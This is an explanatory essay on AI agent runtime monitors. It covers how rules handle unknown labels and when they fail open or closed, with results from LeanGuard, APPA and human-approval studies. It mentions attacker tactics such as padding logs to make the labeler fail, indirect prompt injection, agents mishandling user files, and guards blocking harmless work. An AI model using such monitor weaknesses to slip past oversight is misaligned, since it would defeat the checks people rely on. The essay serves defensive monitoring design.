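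## What should a rule do when the labeler fails or abstains?

Every labeler so far has returned "yes" or "no", but a real one sometimes returns neither. A language model times out, a log is too long for the classifier, a database goes down, or a string looks as much like a live key as like a dummy. A timeout or an outage is a failure, and running the labeler again may fix it. When the string is ambiguous, the labeler abstains, and something else has to determine whether it is a live key. In both cases, the monitor receives a third value, "unknown".

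### How "unknown" passes through a rule

The usual way to compute with three values comes from the logician Stephen Kleene. An operator returns true or false only if the missing value couldn't change the result. Otherwise it returns unknown.

| a | b | not a | a and b | a or b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | true | unknown | unknown | true |
| unknown | false | unknown | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

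The `once` bit is an "or" of the current label and the previous bit, so the first abstention turns a false bit unknown. Later "no" labels leave it unknown, because "false or unknown" is unknown. A "yes" makes it true, and the abstention no longer matters.

| Event | What the agent does | Labeler's `read_secret` | `once(read_secret)` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | opens the bug report | no | false | allow |
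| 2 | prints a build log too long for the labeler | unknown | unknown | allow |
| 3 | runs the tests | no | unknown | allow |
| 4 | posts "tests pass" | no | unknown | undecided |
| 5 | opens a credentials file | yes | true | allow |
| 6 | posts "fixed" | no | true | block |

Events 2, 3 and 5 pass because the rule restricts only sends. At event 4 the verdict depends on what was in the build log, and the monitor can't compute it.

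An abstention lasts as long as a false "yes", but it is easier to repair. If somebody opens the build log and finds no secret, the monitor can change that unknown to "no" and recompute the bit, provided it has stored a list of unresolved events along with the bit.

### A missing label is not a "no"

Most monitors treat every proposition as either true or false, with no third value for unknown. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) points out that standard runtime verification treats a proposition as false whenever the trace doesn't mention it. In its example, a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste must not return to base for decontamination when there is no gamma radiation. In a sample trace, the rover returns at an event with no gamma reading, and the standard monitor reports a violation, even though a broken sensor would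 have produced the same trace.

Ferrando and Malvone replace each proposition with two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false", so a proposition is no longer treated as false when an event contains neither.

When the labeler fails or abstains and the system silently records "no", the effect depends on the rule. In `always(send → not once(read_secret))`, the "not" turns a missing label into a reason to allow the message, so the rule fails open. In `always(pay → once(approved))`, a missing label blocks the payment, so the rule fails closed. A system-wide default of treating errors as false therefore makes some rules fail open and others fail closed.

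Choosing a default for each proposition helps only until two rules use the same proposition in opposite ways. Suppose a second payment rule forbids changing the payee after an approval:

`always(change_payee → not once(approved))`

If the labeler fails to label the user's approval and the monitor records "no", the payment rule blocks a legitimate payment and the payee rule lets the agent swap in a different account. If the monitor records "yes" when the user has not approved, the payment rule allows an unapproved payment and the payee rule blocks a legitimate change of account. Neither default is cautious for both rules, so the monitor has to keep the label as "unknown" through to the verdict.

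LeanGuard, by Sankar and colleagues, does something close to this. When a check needs an order status or an amount and the data is missing or malformed, the evaluator returns an error rather than "false". The system allows a call only if some rule permits it, it meets every requirement, no prohibition applies, and no relevant check ended in an error. Because that last condition sits outside the logic, a rule that negates a failed check cannot cause the call to be allowed.

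This is stricter than Kleene's three-valued logic. Suppose a refund needs either the original card or a manager's approval. The approval is on record, but the card lookup fails. Kleene's logic would allow the refund, because "true or unknown" is true. LeanGuard would deny it if the card lookup counts as a relevant check.

### What failing closed cost in LeanGuard's tests

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, and none of them ran. Of these, 72 (4%) were stopped because of faults in the code that connects LeanGuard to the application, all involving the precision of prices. Failing closed was the only cause of these 72 blocks. There were probably so few because the labels came from a database.

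Agents completed 72.7% of the tasks without a guard, 68.9% when a denial said only that the call had not run, and 70.9% when it also gave feedback by naming the broken rule and offering a hint. The 1.8-point gap between no guard and denials with feedback could be chance. A language model judge flagged 9.7% of unguarded episodes for breaking the benchmark's policy, compared with 5.6% with bare denials and 6.5% with feedback.

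Agents also recovered from denials more often with feedback. They met the missing requirement and then made the call successfully for 48 of 526 denied actions (9.1%), compared with 34 of 620 (5.5%) with bare denials. Total blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The low recovery rates are partly appropriate, since the policy forbids many of these actions outright. Task success rose for four of the five models compared with bare denials, but the overall gain of two points was not statistically significant.

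The guard's effect on ordinary work looks much worse on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, where success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% without the guard to 12.5% with it. The guard also reduced the success rate of direct attacks, where the malicious request comes from the user, from 57.9% to 5.9%. For indirect attacks, which hide instructions in data the agent reads, the rate fell from 22.3% to 3.8%.

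That drop happened because the deployment gave the agent no write permissions, not because of label errors. Tasks that needed to book, trade or file something could not succeed. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely need to write anything, their success rate was 75.1% without the guard and 75.3% with it, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The read-only setting also inflates the measured protection, because it blocks any attack that needs writing.

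Failing closed on unknowns played a smaller part. In six of the seven applications, LeanGuard stopped 15,291 calls in harmless episodes. About 62% lacked authority or approval, and 15% used tools whose effect the system could not determine, such as general shell commands. The two groups can overlap. In the seventh application, a medical one, LeanGuard denied patient registration in every harmless case. Most later calls then failed because the patient didn't exist, so one early denial disrupted the rest of the session, much as a false latch does.

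### Three ways to read an abstention

For `read_secret`, unknowns will be far more common than failed database lookups. Suppose the labeler abstains on 1% of clean events and returns a false "yes" on 0.1%. When the agent reads a secret, the labeler returns "yes" 92% of the time, abstains 6% and returns "no" 2%. Assume also that errors are independent and that the agent sends one message, at event 200.

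| The monitor treats "unknown" as | Clean sessions that latch | Leak allowed after one true read | Questions per clean session |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 89% | 0.2% | 0 |
| "no" | 18% | 6.6% | 0 |
| unknown, and resolves it at the send | 18% | 1.6% | about 2 |

Reading unknown as "yes" raises the effective α from 0.1% to 1.1%, so the chance of at least one false positive in 200 labels is 1 − 0.989^200, or 89%. For this rule, failing closed gives the same verdicts if nobody resolves the unknowns. Reading unknown as "no" keeps that chance at 18% but misses every true secret on which the labeler abstained. It also helps an attacker who can make the labeler fail, for instance by padding a log until it exceeds the length limit.

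If the monitor resolves unknowns only when the agent proposes a send, the false-block rate stays at 18% and the monitor catches any secrets among them, provided the answers are right. A 200-event session has two unknowns on average. The monitor can skip the questions if a "yes" has already latched it, which lowers the average to 1.6 questions per session. About 71% of clean sessions would end with a question, 18% with a false block, and 11% with neither.

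Whoever resolves the unknowns also makes mistakes. If they wrongly confirm a secret 5% of the time, the share of clean sessions that latch rises from 18% to 26%.

Abstentions lead to fewer questions when they depend on the file. A session with 40 distinct files and a stored answer for each averages 0.4 questions, and even treating unknown as "yes" latches only 36% of clean sessions. An outage may instead leave 20 consecutive events unlabeled. If the monitor has kept their contents, it can rerun the labeler before the next send without asking anyone.

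### Carrying unresolved sources

Kravchenko and colleagues build this kind of late resolution into APPA. Companies connect agents to many tools that nobody has annotated, so data from those tools has no security label. APPA marks this data Unknown and gives Unknown no rank between "trusted" and "suspicious", because any rank would be a guess.

For each session, the system stores the label established so far and the set of sources still unresolved. It leaves those sources unresolved while the agent only reads and computes. When a check needs the missing information, such as whether an outside recipient may see the data, a registered procedure called a cast assigns the source a definite label. If no cast applies or the cast fails, the check fails closed, blocking the action. Sessions that never reach a sensitive action don't need to resolve any sources.

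Each cast has a declared ceiling, the most permissive label it may assign, which keeps an inaccurate classifier from labeling everything public. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that resolving a source never loosens the label already established, and that any call that passes would also have passed if every source had been labeled in advance. The second proof assumes that each cast returns a label at least as strict as the correct one. A cast that marks a confidential file as readable by everyone breaks that assumption, so the cast has a β just as the labeler does.

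The unresolved sources form a set, so if each file counts as one source, 20 readings of the same file leave one entry and need one cast.

### Unknown and lost inputs in runtime verification

Kleene's tables can lose information when the same unknown appears twice in a rule. Suppose a policy allows a message if the agent has read no secret, or if it has read one and the recipient is the security team. A message to the security team should be allowed whether or not the agent has read a secret. But if the labeler can't tell whether it has, the tables return unknown, because each half of the "or" is unknown.

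Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, avoid this by storing each missing input as a variable and solving the resulting formula. Their first example adds up a processor's load over the last three readings and checks that the sum is at most 15. The first reading is missing, though it must lie between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. A monitor that tracks ranges can only place the fourth sum between 12 and 20, so it can't tell whether the load exceeded the limit. The symbolic monitor adds the missing reading as a variable and later subtracts the same variable, so it cancels out and leaves a sum of exactly 16, which is a violation.

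The monitor could run out of memory as its formulas gain variables. Kallwies and colleagues prove that constant memory is enough to give the same verdicts as remembering everything when a rule uses only yes/no values or only linear arithmetic, but not always when it mixes the two. In a heart-rate case study, earlier range-based methods never recovered after even a short gap in the input, whereas the symbolic monitor returned to precise verdicts.

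Their monitors also accept assumptions, which may be the most useful feature for agents. If a developer states that a directory listing never displays file contents, the monitor treats every unlabeled listing as a "no" without further checks. The assumption needs to be true, because the monitor relies on it every time.

Sometimes the whole event is missing. Ferguson and colleagues mention messages from a Mars rover mission that arrive out of order, and lost drone telemetry that forces engineers to retune their monitors by hand. Their logic can be used to state precisely when a monitor's verdict can be trusted over a channel with given faults. If the only fault is lost events, the bit for `once` can be wrongly false but never wrongly true, so only a "yes" can be trusted. A lost event can therefore make the rule about secrets fail open and the rule about approvals fail closed. If the events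 are numbered, the monitor can detect a gap and record an unknown there.

An older approach estimates what happened in the gap. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) describes monitors that sometimes switch off to save computing power. A statistical model of the program, learned from complete traces, fills in the missing events and gives the probability that the rule has been broken. The first version often needed more than ten times as much computation as monitoring the events themselves, and later versions precomputed or approximated the calculation.

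In the running rule, if one event in 10,000 reads a secret, a gap of 20 unlabeled events has about a 0.2% chance of containing such a read. If a leak is 100 times as bad as a blocked message, a monitor should block only when that chance reaches about 1%, so it should let the message through. This estimate assumes that gaps fall at random, as they roughly do when a scheduler causes them. It is too low if the labeler fails on very large log files, because those files are where tokens are likely to appear.

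### When is a question worth its price?

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the classical rule for abstaining, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two classes. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention c, and p is the probability that the true answer is "yes". The expected loss is 1 − p for answering "yes" and p for answering "no". Abstaining is best when both exceed c, so when p is between c and 1 − c. At c = 0.2, the labeler should answer when p is below 20% or above 80% and abstain in between. When c is 0.5 or more, abstaining never lowers the expected loss.

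For a send, the two errors have different costs. With Q as the cost of a question, B as that of a wrongly blocked message and L as that of a leak, the same comparison says to ask when the probability of a secret lies between

Q / L and 1 − Q / B

Suppose the labeler abstains on an event. One event in 10,000 is a true read, and the labeler abstains on 6% of those and on 1% of the clean ones, so the probability that this event revealed a secret is about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. If a leak is as bad as 100 blocked messages, asking a developer whether the event revealed a secret prevents harm equal to 0.06 blocked messages on average. If a blocked message takes ten minutes of a developer's time, asking is worthwhile only when the developer can answer in less than 36 seconds, even assuming the answer is always correct.

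A reviewer might be able to check a few highlighted lines in that time, but could not read a 300-line log. The result also assumes that all abstentions are treated alike. If the labeler reports a probability with each one, the monitor can skip the query for a truncated test log at 0.01% and send one for an unfamiliar settings file at 5%.

Chow's rule requires correct probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody knows them exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when they contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Part of the 2020 paper's response is that the labeler needs to know only which side of the threshold p is on, so at c = 0.2 it makes no difference whether p is 88% or 96%. This helps a secret detector little, because its lower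 threshold is at 0.06%, where calibration is hardest to check. The 2018 paper also describes a method that caps the share of abstentions and minimizes the cost under that cap. A limit on questions per session would work the same way.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tests how much abstaining helps a language-model labeler. The system labels each tool by its consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, then applies the user's rules to those labels. With a rule that forbids one kind of action, wrong labels let through 14% of the tools the rule should have stopped and stopped 4% of the others. When the system sent low-confidence labels to the user, the share of forbidden tools that could pass without review fell to 11%, but the share of allowed tools that were needlessly interrupted rose to 7%. If one tool in ten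 is forbidden, that is nine more needless interruptions for each extra forbidden tool caught.

The gain was small because only 3 of 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold, and the fallback can't catch mistakes made with high confidence. Repeated labeling revealed more uncertainty. When Yan labeled ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels across runs, and some of these had confidence scores above the threshold. A labeler could abstain whenever repeated runs disagree, although Yan didn't test this and it requires labeling each tool several times.

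### The person who answers

Asking a person helps only if their answers are better than the labeler's. Yan also had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or denied every action, a second saw only the ten that a model had escalated, and a third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" beforehand.

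| Group | Prompts per person | Approved, of prompts about actions beyond the task |
|---|---|---|
| Decided every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| Decided what a model escalated | 10.0 | 46% |
| Wrote standing rules | 10.9 | 67% |

Fewer prompts did not make people stricter. Seven of the ten escalated actions went beyond the task, and people approved almost half of those seven. People who wrote rules chose "ask" in 114 of 140 cases, so they mostly postponed the decision and then said yes. The comparison is uneven because they saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask". The actions were also fairly mild. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and no real money or data was at stake.

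Over longer periods, reviewers do seem to become more lenient. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same months, approval of human-written changes in the same repositories declined. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and Yu and colleagues do not claim to have shown the cause. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which fits declining attention better than earned trust.

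Too many prompts can also lead users to turn off review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files, and human review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

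*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, finds the same weakness in most production systems, which show the user a raw command on a single line. According to the survey, asking only about risky actions is the one approach claimed to combine low user fatigue with high security, but no production system it found used this approach. Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers screen actions by risk, but they rarely prompt the user.

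The earlier calculation assumed that people always answer correctly. These approval rates can stand in for the unknown error rate if we assume that people clear a real secret as often as they approved actions they should have refused.

| Who resolves the unknowns | Real secrets wrongly cleared | Leak allowed after one true read | Longest worthwhile question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody who is always right | 0% | 1.6% | 36 seconds |
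| People like Yan's, deciding every action | 40% | 3.6% | 22 seconds |
| People like Yan's, with standing rules | 67% | 4.9% | 12 seconds |
| People like Anthropic's paid testers | 86% | 5.9% | 5 seconds |
| Nobody, unknown counts as "no" | 100% | 6.6% | not applicable |

The substitution is crude. People may well answer a factual question like "Does this file contain a live key?" better than "Allow this action?". But a developer who sees one real secret in 1,700 questions has good reason to stop checking, and the participants in these studies saw dangerous actions far more often than that.

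The form of the question also affects later sends. If the user says that the file holds placeholders, the monitor can store that answer and change the unknown to "no" for every later send. If the user only allows the message, the file stays unresolved and the next send raises the same question. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns that repeated approval of agents' permission requests may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference. Ten quick answers of "not a secret" about ten settings files are therefore poor grounds for exempting settings files in general.
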